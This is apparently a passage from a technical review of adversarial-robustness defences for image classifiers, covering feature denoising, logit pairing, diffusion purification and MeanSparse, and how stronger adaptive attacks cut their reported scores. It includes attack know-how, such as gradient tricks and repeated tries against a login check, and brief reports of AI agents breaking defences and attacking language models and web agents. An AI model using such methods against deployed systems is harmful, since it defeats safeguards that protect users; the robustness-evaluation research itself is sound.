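| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 30% | 79% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 37% | 87% |

In the March tests, much of the difficulty was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real-world defences running in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. Masked gradients stopped some of the other attempts. In one case, the model replaced a non-differentiable step with a made-up gradient that added up the pixel values, which gave the attack no useful direction.

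These models are well over a year old, and later ones are much better at programming, so current agents can probably break many more defences. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents have also designed new white-box attacks on language models, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. It argues that every new defence should have to withstand such automated attacks. That seems reasonable for image classifiers too, since the March 2025 agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

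## How feature denoising held up under stronger attacks

The denoising network's 42.6% robust accuracy was measured against a random-target attack, in which the attacker tried to make the network classify each image as one randomly chosen class. Qin and colleagues later ran an untargeted attack on the published network with the same perturbation limit, 16/255, and measured 7.5% robust accuracy.

### The untargeted retest

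Qin and colleagues compared two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks, one plain and one with denoising blocks. They used the weights that Xie and colleagues had published at 16/255, and trained both networks themselves at 4/255. They attacked the first 1,000 ImageNet test images with an untargeted margin-loss attack and a random-target attack.

Both attacks took 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. They computed each step with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks, because Qin and colleagues had consistently found that it produced stronger attacks than using the sign of the gradient.

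| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, untargeted | Target success rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | Plain | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | With denoising blocks | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 4/255 | Plain | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | With denoising blocks | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |

Out of 1,000 images, the denoising network classified 12 more correctly than the plain one at 16/255 and eight fewer at 4/255. The 1,000 images don't seem to be unusually hard, since both published networks scored slightly higher on the clean versions than on all 50,000 validation images.

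At 4/255, the network that Qin and colleagues trained for local linearity, without denoising blocks, scored more than seven points higher than both networks. At 16/255 it scored 6.1%, no better than either of them.

### One random class or any wrong class

The scores of 42.6% and 7.5% are compatible because they measure resistance to different attackers. Suppose an attacker can push an image into 50 of the 999 wrong classes. A random target falls outside those 50 about 95% of the time, so a random-target attack will usually leave the image correctly classified or, at worst, push it into some third class. An untargeted attacker needs only one of the 50 and should always succeed. More steps don't remove this difference, because an attacker who takes 2,000 steps towards "space heater" may never try the much easier "wall clock".

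An untargeted attack can lower accuracy substantially even when few wrong classes are reachable. At 4/255, the random-target attack on the denoising network succeeded on four of 1,000 images, which suggests that the attacker could reach about four of the 999 wrong classes on an average image, though four successes allow only a rough estimate. The untargeted attack still cut accuracy from 69.7% to 38.9%. At 16/255, a target success rate of 38% corresponds to about 380 reachable classes per image, and very few images have no reachable class.

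The training also favoured the networks in tests against random-target attacks. Xie and colleagues trained both networks on attacks of this kind, so each image got 110 random targets over the 110 epochs. There was only about a 42% chance that at least one of these was among the five classes most similar to the correct one. Other images of the same class had different random targets, which partly made up for this, but most of the training went into resisting unlikely errors.

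Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, criticise training against targeted attacks because the min-max objective calls for an untargeted attack. They suspected that untargeted training would work better, and Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) confirmed this on Tiny ImageNet in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*.

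Some of the fall from 42.6% to 7.5% may also come from a better search, since Qin and colleagues used a different loss, a different optimiser and 20 starting points. The published figures don't separate the two causes. For random targets, Xie and colleagues report only how often the network classified images correctly, and Qin and colleagues report only how often the attacker reached the target. The two results are consistent, because if 38% of images end up in the target class, robust accuracy can be at most 62%, well above the reported 42.6%.

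Which score better measures the network's robustness depends on the errors a defender wants to prevent. A defender who wants to prevent every kind of error should use the 7.5% score. The random-target results are more relevant to a defender worried about one particular error, although they are still only an average over many pairs of true and target classes.

### What 1,000 images can show

A robust accuracy measured on a sample of images has a standard error of

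$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the accuracy and $n$ the number of images. For 39% on 1,000 images, that is $\sqrt{0.39\times0.61/1000}$, or about 1.5 percentage points. If the errors of two networks are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.2 points.

At 4/255, the plain network's measured accuracy was 0.8 points higher than that of the network with denoising blocks. Within two standard errors, the true effect of the blocks could be anything from a loss of about five points to a gain of about three and a half. At 16/255, both accuracies are much lower, so the standard error of the gap is only 1.1 points. The blocks showed a measured gain of 1.2 points, but the true effect could be anything from a loss of one point to a gain of more than three.

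The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both networks were tested on the same images and some of the chance variation cancels out. Calculating it requires both networks' results for each image. If the two networks disagreed on 100 of the 1,000 images at 4/255, the standard error of the gap would be about 1.0 point. With that error, the results would count against a three-point gain at this budget but couldn't rule out a one-point gain.

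The original comparison used 50,000 images, which makes the standard error of the gap only about 0.3 points, so the blocks did help these particular networks against random-target PGD. The retest is too small to establish whether they help against untargeted attacks.

A full-size test would be feasible. The untargeted attack computes 4,000 gradients per image (200 steps from 20 starting points), twice as many as the 2,000-step attack that Xie and colleagues ran on the whole validation set. Detecting a one-point gap near 39% accuracy would take about 19,000 images, if a gap counts as detectable when it is twice its standard error. Attacking every wrong class separately would take much more computation, and Qin and colleagues left that test out for ImageNet because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs.

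### Who trained the model, and is the budget too large?

Another weakness of the 4/255 comparison is that Qin and colleagues, who were proposing a rival method, trained the denoising network themselves. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Their versions of three other defences on CIFAR-10 did perform at least as well as the published ones, but they couldn't get competitive results from TRADES on ImageNet, so reproducing a defence at that scale was evidently not routine. The 16/255 comparison avoids this problem because it used the original weights.

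In images attacked with a budget of 16/255, Qin and colleagues found what appeared to be parts of other objects laid over the original picture. In one photograph of a bobsled, the attack had erased the kerb of the track and added faint shapes to the white background. They concluded that 16/255 is probably too large, since an adversarial change is supposed to leave what a person sees mostly intact.

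Their example came from an attack on their own network, so it doesn't show exactly what the denoising network faced. Still, if some attacked images really do contain parts of a washing machine, answering "washer" is a less serious failure than the score implies. This objection applies equally to the 42.6% and the 7.5%, because both attacks used the same budget, and it leaves the comparison between the two networks fair. But it does weaken the conclusion that a network with 7.5% robust accuracy is useless against changes that people can't see. Testing the published 16/255 network at smaller budgets would be a better way to check that conclusion.

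### Noise that fills the map

The small worked example of the dot-product filter suggests one way an attacker could get past a denoising block. There the filter strengthened a pattern that three of the four positions shared and weakened an isolated one. Now suppose the attacker creates a false pattern that is as strong and as widespread as the true one, so that two positions hold (2, 0) and two hold (0, 2). The matrix that the filter applies at every position becomes

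$$C=\frac{1}{4}\left[2\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+2\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=2I.$$

The filter doubles everything. The true pattern becomes (4, 0), the false one becomes (0, 4), and their ratio stays at 1.

Other filters do no better here. If the neighbourhood covers all four positions, the mean and median filters both output (1, 1) everywhere. The Gaussian version, without learned changes, gives about (1.89, 0.11) where the true pattern was and (0.11, 1.89) where the false one was. The two patterns are mirror images, so a filter that treats all channels alike cannot distinguish the object's pattern from the false one. Only learned weights could favour the true channel, and they would have to do so for every image.

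This is an illustration, not a finding about the published network. Qin and colleagues measured accuracy and did not examine the feature maps, so their results don't show whether successful attacks produce widespread noise of this kind. But a white-box attacker computes gradients through the filter, and those gradients would steer the attack towards false patterns that survive it. An untargeted attacker also has 999 wrong classes to choose from, and may need only one whose pattern gets through the filter.

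### Other retests

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested the published denoising network and seven other ImageNet models on 1,000 randomly chosen images. The denoising network did best against the untargeted white-box attacks. They took this as evidence for PGD-based adversarial training. The comparison included no adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the denoising blocks, so it could not show what the blocks added. The iterative attacks also took only 20 steps, far fewer than those of Qin and colleagues.

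Against black-box attacks that query the model, two defences that randomise their input usually scored higher than the denoising network. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the defences' random predictions, which make the gradient harder for the attacker to estimate. They included several defences of this type knowing that white-box attacks had already broken them, so the black-box ranking does not reliably show which model is safest.

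One AutoAttack result looks much worse for denoising, but it is hard to interpret. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) lists a model called "Denoise" with 62.0% clean accuracy, 6.8% under PGD and 1.5% under AutoAttack. The main text does not give the attack budget or the source of the weights. The table is headed ResNet-50, whereas Dong and colleagues tested a ResNet-152, so this may be a different model from the published one. The other defences in the table scored 0.2% or less under AutoAttack.

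The same tests also show that transferred attacks can be misleading. Guo and colleagues made adversarial images using another network, Inception-v3, and tested each model on them. The "Denoise" model scored 63.1% against this version of PGD, slightly above its accuracy on clean images, and even an undefended network scored 70.6%. They conclude that transferred attacks may be a poor measure of robustness, especially on large datasets. The attackers in the 2018 competition, which a denoising network won, also relied on transfer, but their attacks were much stronger.

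### What became of the 27.9% baseline

Xie and colleagues took their 27.9% baseline from adversarial logit pairing. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, noted that earlier ImageNet defences had error rates of 99% under strong multi-step attacks, and presented the method as the first to bring PGD training to that scale. It adds a penalty to the training loss for any difference between the logits $z$ of a clean image and those of its attacked version:

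$$L(x,y)+\lambda\,\|z(x)-z(x+\delta)\|^2.$$

The formula for logit pairing resembles the one for TRADES, but logit pairing takes its change δ from an ordinary attack on a label, while TRADES searches for the change that moves the output furthest. In the released ImageNet model, the loss $L$ applied to clean images only.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked that model, starting with the original evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 was enough to lower its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps and random targets at 16/255, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's chosen class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%. In their plots, the loss surface around test images was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's. The attack needed more steps to converge but still succeeded.

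Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said that the 27.9% had come from different models, which they had not released. Nobody outside the team could therefore check the original figure. Mosbach and colleagues raised another objection, that the released model had trained without adversarial examples in its main loss, while the paper mainly recommended combining pairing with adversarial training. They tested the combination on Tiny ImageNet, with random targets and a budget of 16/255:

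| Training | Clean | 10 steps | 400 steps | 400 steps, 100 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Half clean, half attacked images | 46.3% | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same, with pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| Attacked images only | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| The same, with pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model ranks first after ten attack steps but last after the full attack. Pairing seems to help when half the training images are clean. Adding it to that kind of training raised robust accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points across Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. Adding it to training on attacked images only changed robust accuracy by between −2.3 and +0.2 points, and on Tiny ImageNet it also lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the gains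 came from real robustness or from a loss surface that is harder to search.

One later explanation is that the penalty mostly restrains the logits. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) treats pairing as one of a family of such penalties and examines how much the pairing itself contributes. Logit pairing is still useful outside security. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) found that a Tiny ImageNet model with logit pairing changed its predictions about 41% less often under ordinary disturbances such as noise, blur and simulated weather.

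Feature denoising held up much better than logit pairing when retested. Under random-target attacks with a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attacker succeeded on 38% of images against the denoising network and 98.6% against the released logit pairing model. But the attacker succeeded on only 40% against an adversarially trained ResNet-152 without denoising blocks, so the blocks account for very little of that difference.

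### Attention and network design at equal size

A non-local block is a form of self-attention, so later studies of attention in robust networks are relevant to whether feature denoising was a sound idea, but they have to control for network size. *RobArch* (2023), a study of network components on ImageNet, points out that extra parameters alone can improve robustness, and that earlier studies often credited a design change without holding the parameter count fixed. When it held the count fixed, design still mattered a great deal. Its smallest network beat a ResNet-50 by 9.18 points under AutoAttack and was more robust than a wider ResNet with 2.6 times as many parameters.

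Design changes often bring smaller gains than that. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports consistent improvements of one to three points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 across several training methods and network sizes. The 3.4-point gain from denoising blocks is therefore about what a good design change can achieve, although the datasets and attacks differ too much for a close comparison.

The evidence on attention itself is mixed. *Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) found that transformers often generalised better under attack than convolutional networks of similar size. It associates the advantage with more attention blocks, and with attention that covers the whole image instead of a small window. That would favour non-local filters over local ones, as the black-box tests of denoising blocks did.

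In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) adversarially trained a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network without attention, which reached 46.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. The attention-based XCiT reached 41.7%, and a ResNet-50 scored about ten points below the ConvNeXt. A network therefore does not need attention to be robust, and other parts of a modern design can improve robustness more than denoising blocks added to an old one.

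These studies mostly compare whole networks that differ in many ways, so they can't isolate the effect of a non-local block. The clearest evidence of that effect is still the null-block comparison by Xie and colleagues, in which the filters did better, but its white-box attacks used random targets and ran for at most 100 steps.

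## Other denoising and filtering defences

A denoising block filters features in the middle of a network and relies on adversarial training to make the filter useful. Other defences filter the image before it enters the network, or change which features each layer passes on. Some of them leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so they do not require adversarial training.

### Cleaning the image first

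Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained an ordinary image denoiser to predict the perturbation in an attacked ImageNet photograph and subtract it, using the remaining pixel error as the training loss. For perturbations of 16/255, the denoiser cut the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy on the denoised images was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% it scored with no denoiser. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error but gave 36.7% accuracy.

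To explain this, they measured the relative error at each layer $l$ of the classifier, where $f_l$ stands for the layer's features, $x$ for the clean image and $\hat{x}$ for the denoised one:

$$E_l=\frac{\|f_l(\hat{x})-f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}.$$

The error left after denoising was small in the pixels but grew from layer to layer. By the last layer, it was far larger than the error that random noise caused and close to the error in the attacked image before denoising.

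The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is trained to minimise the difference between the classifier's logits for the denoised image and the clean one, rather than the difference between their pixels. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Training used 210,000 attacked images made from 30,000 originals. The table compares HGD with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial images made with other networks. The perturbation budget in the table is 16/255.

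| Defence | Clean | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.4% | 41.0% |
| Pixel denoiser | 75.3% | 13.8% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| HGD | 76.2% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

HGD's output images contained more pixel noise than the attacked images. HGD removes part of the perturbation and also adds a counter-perturbation that steers the classifier back to the correct label.

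HGD won the defence track of the 2017 competition against 106 other teams, but later scored 0.04% in the black-box test of denoising blocks. Its own evaluation had a serious gap, because the attacks in the third column computed gradients for the classifier and ignored the denoiser. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that "oblivious" would be a better name for these attacks than "white-box". The denoiser is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so an attacker can include it in the gradient computation. In 2018 Anish Athalye and Nicholas Carlini reduced accuracy to 0% by running existing attacks through the denoiser and the classifier together.

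### How much of the perturbation has to go

Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, tested how good a denoiser would need to be. They had both the clean and attacked versions of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, so they could remove an exact share of each perturbation, chosen at random, without damaging the picture, which no real denoiser can do.

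Deleting half of the perturbation from single-step attacks at 8/255 barely improved a ResNet-152's accuracy. Deleting 80% raised it from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean images. Even at 1/255, deleting 80% left accuracy nearly 30 points lower than on clean images.

The linear explanation of adversarial examples predicts roughly this. Deleting a random 80% of a perturbation leaves about a fifth of its effect on the logits, so a damaged perturbation of 8/255 should do as much harm as an intact one of 1.6/255. Without any defence, the same network scored 16.4% against intact single-step attacks at 1/255 and 11% at 2/255. An ordinary classifier is so fragile that a fifth of an attack is still a strong attack. (Multi-step perturbations were easier to weaken, which Niu and colleagues put down to single-step attacks making larger changes.)

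Many filters, including JPEG compression, rely on perturbations consisting mostly of fine detail. Niu and colleagues split multi-step perturbations of 8/255 into four frequency bands and deleted them one at a time. Accuracy was 2% when they deleted only the low-frequency band and 0% when they deleted only one of the three high-frequency bands. It rose to 70% when they deleted the low-frequency band and two of the high-frequency bands together. When they deleted 75% of the disturbance from an autoencoder's features, accuracy was about 48%, so filtering features instead of pixels doesn't solve the problem.

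Simple filters do even worse when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested them on pictures of web-shop pages shown to AI agents. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the filter and 8.3% when the attack took it into account. With added random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so each figure could be off by about ten points, but both falls are much larger than that.

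### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at a time. DiffPure (2022) uses one as a filter. It first drowns the perturbation in random noise,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n,$$

where $n$ is standard normal noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. It then runs the diffusion model's denoising steps from $t$ back to a clean image and gives that image to an ordinary classifier. A larger $t$ hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *ADBM* (2024) found that clean accuracy fell steadily and robust accuracy rose as $t$ increased.

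DiffPure reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. Without a defence, a network of that design scores 0% on RobustBench.

That result came from an attack with poor gradients. A proper attack on a purifier has to differentiate through the whole chain of denoising steps, and storing every step takes too much memory. DiffPure's evaluation used an approximation that needs less memory. *DiffAttack* (2023) identifies vanishing or exploding gradients along the chain and the randomness of the noise as further obstacles. AutoAttack performs poorly under these conditions, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found it weaker than PGD with gradients averaged over many purifications.

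Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient by gradient checkpointing. Their attack saves only the image and the noise at each step. It then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time and multiplying its gradient into the total. This takes more computation, but the graphics memory it needs no longer grows with the number of steps. *ADBM* had used the same technique earlier. All these figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

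| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| DiffPure's own, approximate gradient | 70.64% |
| *ADBM*, exact gradient, DDPM sampler | 45.83% |
| *ADBM*, exact gradient, DDIM sampler | 41.21% |
| Du and colleagues, one purification per image | 45.69% |
| Du and colleagues, 50 purifications per image | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues, a DDPM purifier, 50 purifications | 35.29% |

Two separate groups got results within a few points of each other, so the true figure is probably no higher than about 45%. That is still a large gain for a defence that doesn't change the classifier. Purification with energy-based models, an older, related method, kept only 6.08% when Du and colleagues attacked it in the same way.

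Adversarial training does better on this dataset. A WideResNet-28-10 trained adversarially with 20 million synthetic images from a diffusion model scores 67.31% on RobustBench. On present evidence, then, a diffusion model helps more as a source of training images than as a filter.

The results are closer on ImageNet. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports 42.15% accuracy at 4/255 for Lee and Kim's purifier in front of a ResNet-50, under PGD with averaged gradients. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 in Croce and Hein's comparison scored about 36%. But the two tests used different attacks, and the purifier's lead would disappear if exact gradients lowered its accuracy even half as much as they lowered DiffPure's on CIFAR-10.

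### Randomness and repeated attempts

Averaging gradients over many purifications assumes that the same perturbation works against most of them. *DiffHammer*, by Wang, Fu and colleagues, shows how this can fail. Suppose half of the purified copies are misclassified when a pixel gets brighter and the other half when it gets darker. The average gradient is zero, so the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, although changing it in either direction would fool the classifier half the time. *DiffHammer* searches for the largest group of purifications that share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 66.62%, compared with 69.80% for PGD with plain averaging, and came close to its best result after 26 steps instead of 125.

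An attacker who needs only one success, for example to get past a login check, can submit the same image repeatedly. If each purification has a 20% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries is $1-0.8^{10}$, or 89%. When Wang and colleagues counted an image as correct only if the classifier got it right every time, DiffPure's accuracy under their attack fell to 35.16%. Some of these errors would occur without an attack, since unmodified images scored only 76.56% by the same rule. The rule suits a login check that allows repeated attempts, but it may be too strict for a car that can combine its answers from many photographs of a sign.

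One way to strengthen diffusion purification is to purify an image many times and take a majority vote over the classifier's predictions. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found that voting partly improved robustness, but they then defeated it with perturbations adapted from an attack on deepfake watermarks. They argue that a gradient attack mainly steers the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier's output becomes adversarial. If they are right, the classifier will tend to misclassify many of the purified copies together, which would limit the benefit of voting.

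Researchers still use the inflated scores. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) warns that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defences. Two months later, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) used an AutoAttack figure of 71.29% for DiffPure as the baseline for a new randomised network, although beating that figure is much easier than beating a strong defence.

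### Selecting features inside the network

The k-winners-take-all activation keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With $k=1$, a layer holding (3.0, 2.9, 1.0) outputs (3.0, 0, 0). If an attacker raises the second value by 0.2, the output becomes (0, 3.1, 0). The attacker can't predict this jump from the gradient, which is zero for the second value until that value exceeds 3.0. The function has many such jumps, which disrupt gradient attacks without making the network more stable.

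RobustBench lists a k-winners-take-all network with 79.28% clean accuracy and 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of the gradient-free Square attack, combined with one run of AutoPGD, lowered the latter to 7.40%. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke the method by sampling the loss at many nearby points to estimate a smoothed gradient, which reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with this activation to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of that kind far higher accuracy under attack, so adding the activation made the classifier less robust.

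Three later designs filter whole channels or regions and train adversarially with the filter in place:

- Channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS, 2021) attaches a small classifier to a layer. The layer then multiplies each channel by the weight that the small classifier gives it for the predicted class.
- Channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS, 2021) calculates each channel's importance from the gradients of the leading logits and scales the channels accordingly.
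- Feature separation and recalibration (FSR, 2023) learns a mask that splits each feature map into a helpful part and a misleading part. It adjusts the misleading part to recover useful information instead of discarding it.

A filter that depends on a prediction can amplify a wrong one. Suppose the small classifier in CAS gives two channels the weights (0.9, 0.1) for "stop sign" and (0.1, 0.9) for "go sign", and an attack changes the channel averages from (4, 1) to (2.4, 2.6). The small classifier then scores "stop sign" at 2.42 and "go sign" at 2.58, so it picks "go sign", and the layer multiplies the channels by that class's weights, which changes the averages to (0.24, 2.34). The two channels were nearly equal before this step, but afterwards the one that favours the wrong class is almost ten times as large as the other. An attacker with full access to the model could target the small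 classifier directly, so tests of any such design should include that attack. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking has no entry for CAS, CIFS or FSR.

### Resampling feature statistics

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness*, use random noise in place of selection. Their module, FSU, takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of one channel for one image, and shifts both at random:

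$$\hat\mu=\mu+\alpha\,\epsilon_1\,\Sigma_\mu,\qquad \hat\sigma=\sigma+\beta\,\epsilon_2\,\Sigma_\sigma,\qquad \hat z=\hat\sigma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\hat\mu.$$

The values $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are standard normal draws, α and β set the amount of noise, and $\Sigma_\mu$ and $\Sigma_\sigma$ measure how much the means and standard deviations vary between the images in the batch. Suppose a channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the draws change these to 2.4 and 0.4. A feature of 3.0, which is two standard deviations above the mean, becomes 3.2, and a feature of 1.5 becomes 2.0.

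FSU is motivated by a finding that attacks make images more alike by shrinking the variation in these statistics, so it puts some variation back. But the finding may not be general, because it includes a fall in the average variance within each channel, whereas Xie and Yuille found larger variances for attacked images.

FSU has no weights to train, so a developer can add it to a network that is already trained. In the main result, FSU raised robust accuracy to between 50% and 80% in networks that had collapsed under the Carlini–Wagner attack. This is one of the easier attacks for a noisy defence to resist, because it usually looks for the smallest change that causes an error. Many of its images therefore lie just across the decision boundary, where a little random noise can push them back. FSU depends on the other images in the batch, so when an image is processed alone, $\Sigma_\mu$ and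 $\Sigma_\sigma$ are zero and the module does nothing, unless the developer supplies statistics from elsewhere.

### MeanSparse

MeanSparse (2024) starts from a network that has already been through adversarial training and adds an operator next to its activation functions. The builder measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel's features on the training images. The operator then replaces every feature near the mean with the mean itself:

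$$y=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |x-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma,\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The setting α determines the width of the blocked band. The MeanSparse paper argues that small variations around the mean contribute little to clean accuracy but can be exploited by an attacker. The claim about accuracy is well supported, since MeanSparse lowered clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points on all three CIFAR networks that RobustBench lists.

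Suppose μ is 1.0, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.2, so the operator blocks everything between 0.9 and 1.1. An attacker raises each of four features by 0.05:

| Feature before | Feature after | Output before | Output after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.08 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.13 |

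The operator removes the first change completely, as intended. But it more than doubles the second and fourth changes, because those features cross the edge of the band, where the output jumps.

If the features follow a normal distribution, about 16% of them lie inside this band, where the gradient is zero. An ordinary gradient attack therefore misses about 16% of the effect of raising every feature slightly. The jumps at the band's two edges make up for nearly all of this, so the average output rises 99.8% as much as it would without MeanSparse. In this simplified case, MeanSparse hides part of the attacker's influence from the gradient but removes almost none of it.

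The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), with a substitute gradient that doesn't vanish inside the band. RobustBench records the results of AutoPGD with this change for CIFAR-10 and, in RobustBench's separate ranking, for CIFAR-100, both at 8/255:

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, AutoAttack | With it, AutoPGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
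| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, networks with the operator scored one to two points higher than those without it. Once the attack could get a gradient through the operator, all three scored lower than the versions without it. Two of the deficits, 0.6 and 0.4 points, are within sampling error for 10,000 test images. The third, 2.1 points, is larger than sampling error would explain, so the operator probably harmed at least one network. Attacking the unmodified networks harder is unlikely to change the comparison much, because a later attack lowered the CIFAR-100 network's score by only 0.01 points.

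RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy recorded for each. In April 2026, the unmodified WideResNet-94-16 ranked first, and the two CIFAR-10 versions of MeanSparse ranked second and seventh. *VanillaBench* (2026), a survey of leaderboard results from July, still lists the higher AutoAttack score of 75.28% for MeanSparse.

On ImageNet, at 4/255, the first version of MeanSparse raised the AutoAttack record from 59.56% to 59.64%. A later version built on a Swin-L, a large attention-based network, reached 62.12%, according to *VanillaBench*. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists another version, built on a ConvNeXt-L, as sixth on RobustBench's ImageNet ranking. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) took new ImageNet measurements but left out the MeanSparse networks because it had already used the networks they were built on.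 The ImageNet scores therefore still come from AutoAttack. BPDA lowered the CIFAR scores by 2.2 to 3.1 points, and a similar loss on ImageNet would cancel most or all of the Swin-L version's 2.6-point lead over the earlier record of 59.56%.

### Which gains survived

Another example on RobustBench adds a stable neural ODE block to an adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16. The block makes features evolve towards fixed points, so that small disturbances should die away. It appeared to raise robust accuracy from 66.56% to 71.28%, but attacking the original network and feeding the resulting images to the modified one reduced accuracy to 64.20%.

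The table shows the change in robust accuracy from each filter, in percentage points. The last column uses the strongest recorded attack that takes the filter into account.

| Filter | Classifier adversarially trained? | First reported gain | Gain under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGD (ImageNet, 16/255) | No | +54.8 | None |
| Diffusion purification (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | No | +70.6 | +35 to +46 |
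| Stable neural ODE (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Yes | +4.7 | −2.4 |
| MeanSparse (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 8/255) | Yes | +1.0 to +2.1 | −2.1 to −0.4 |
| Non-local denoising blocks (ImageNet, 16/255) | Yes | +3.4, random targets | +1.2, untargeted, within sampling error |

Diffusion purification is the only filter here that still shows a clear gain, and that gain is measured on a classifier with no robustness of its own. Purification may not add anything to an adversarially trained classifier. *DiffHammer* reports that purifiers can make robust classifiers worse.

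The reported gains from adding filters to adversarially trained networks are about as large as the errors in the tests. AutoAttack overestimated the robust accuracy of MeanSparse by two to three points, which is more than its apparent improvement. The gain from denoising blocks is more credible because it was measured with an attack that computed gradients through the filter. Anyone who adds a filter to a robust network can first run the quick check that exposed the weakness of the neural ODE block, which is to attack the network without the filter and then test the resulting images on the network with it.

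## Measuring protection for chosen pairs of classes

The gains in the last comparison are averages over every class, but many attackers need only one kind of error. Someone who wants a banned image to pass as allowed has no use for an error that labels a dog as a cat. An evaluator judging a defence against that attacker has to measure the target success rate separately for each harmful pair of classes.

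### Filling in the matrix

The first step is to list the harmful pairs of classes. The order within each pair matters, because making a classifier label a stop sign as a speed limit sign is a different attack from the reverse and does different harm. A problem with $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ ordered pairs, which is 90 for ten classes and 999,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

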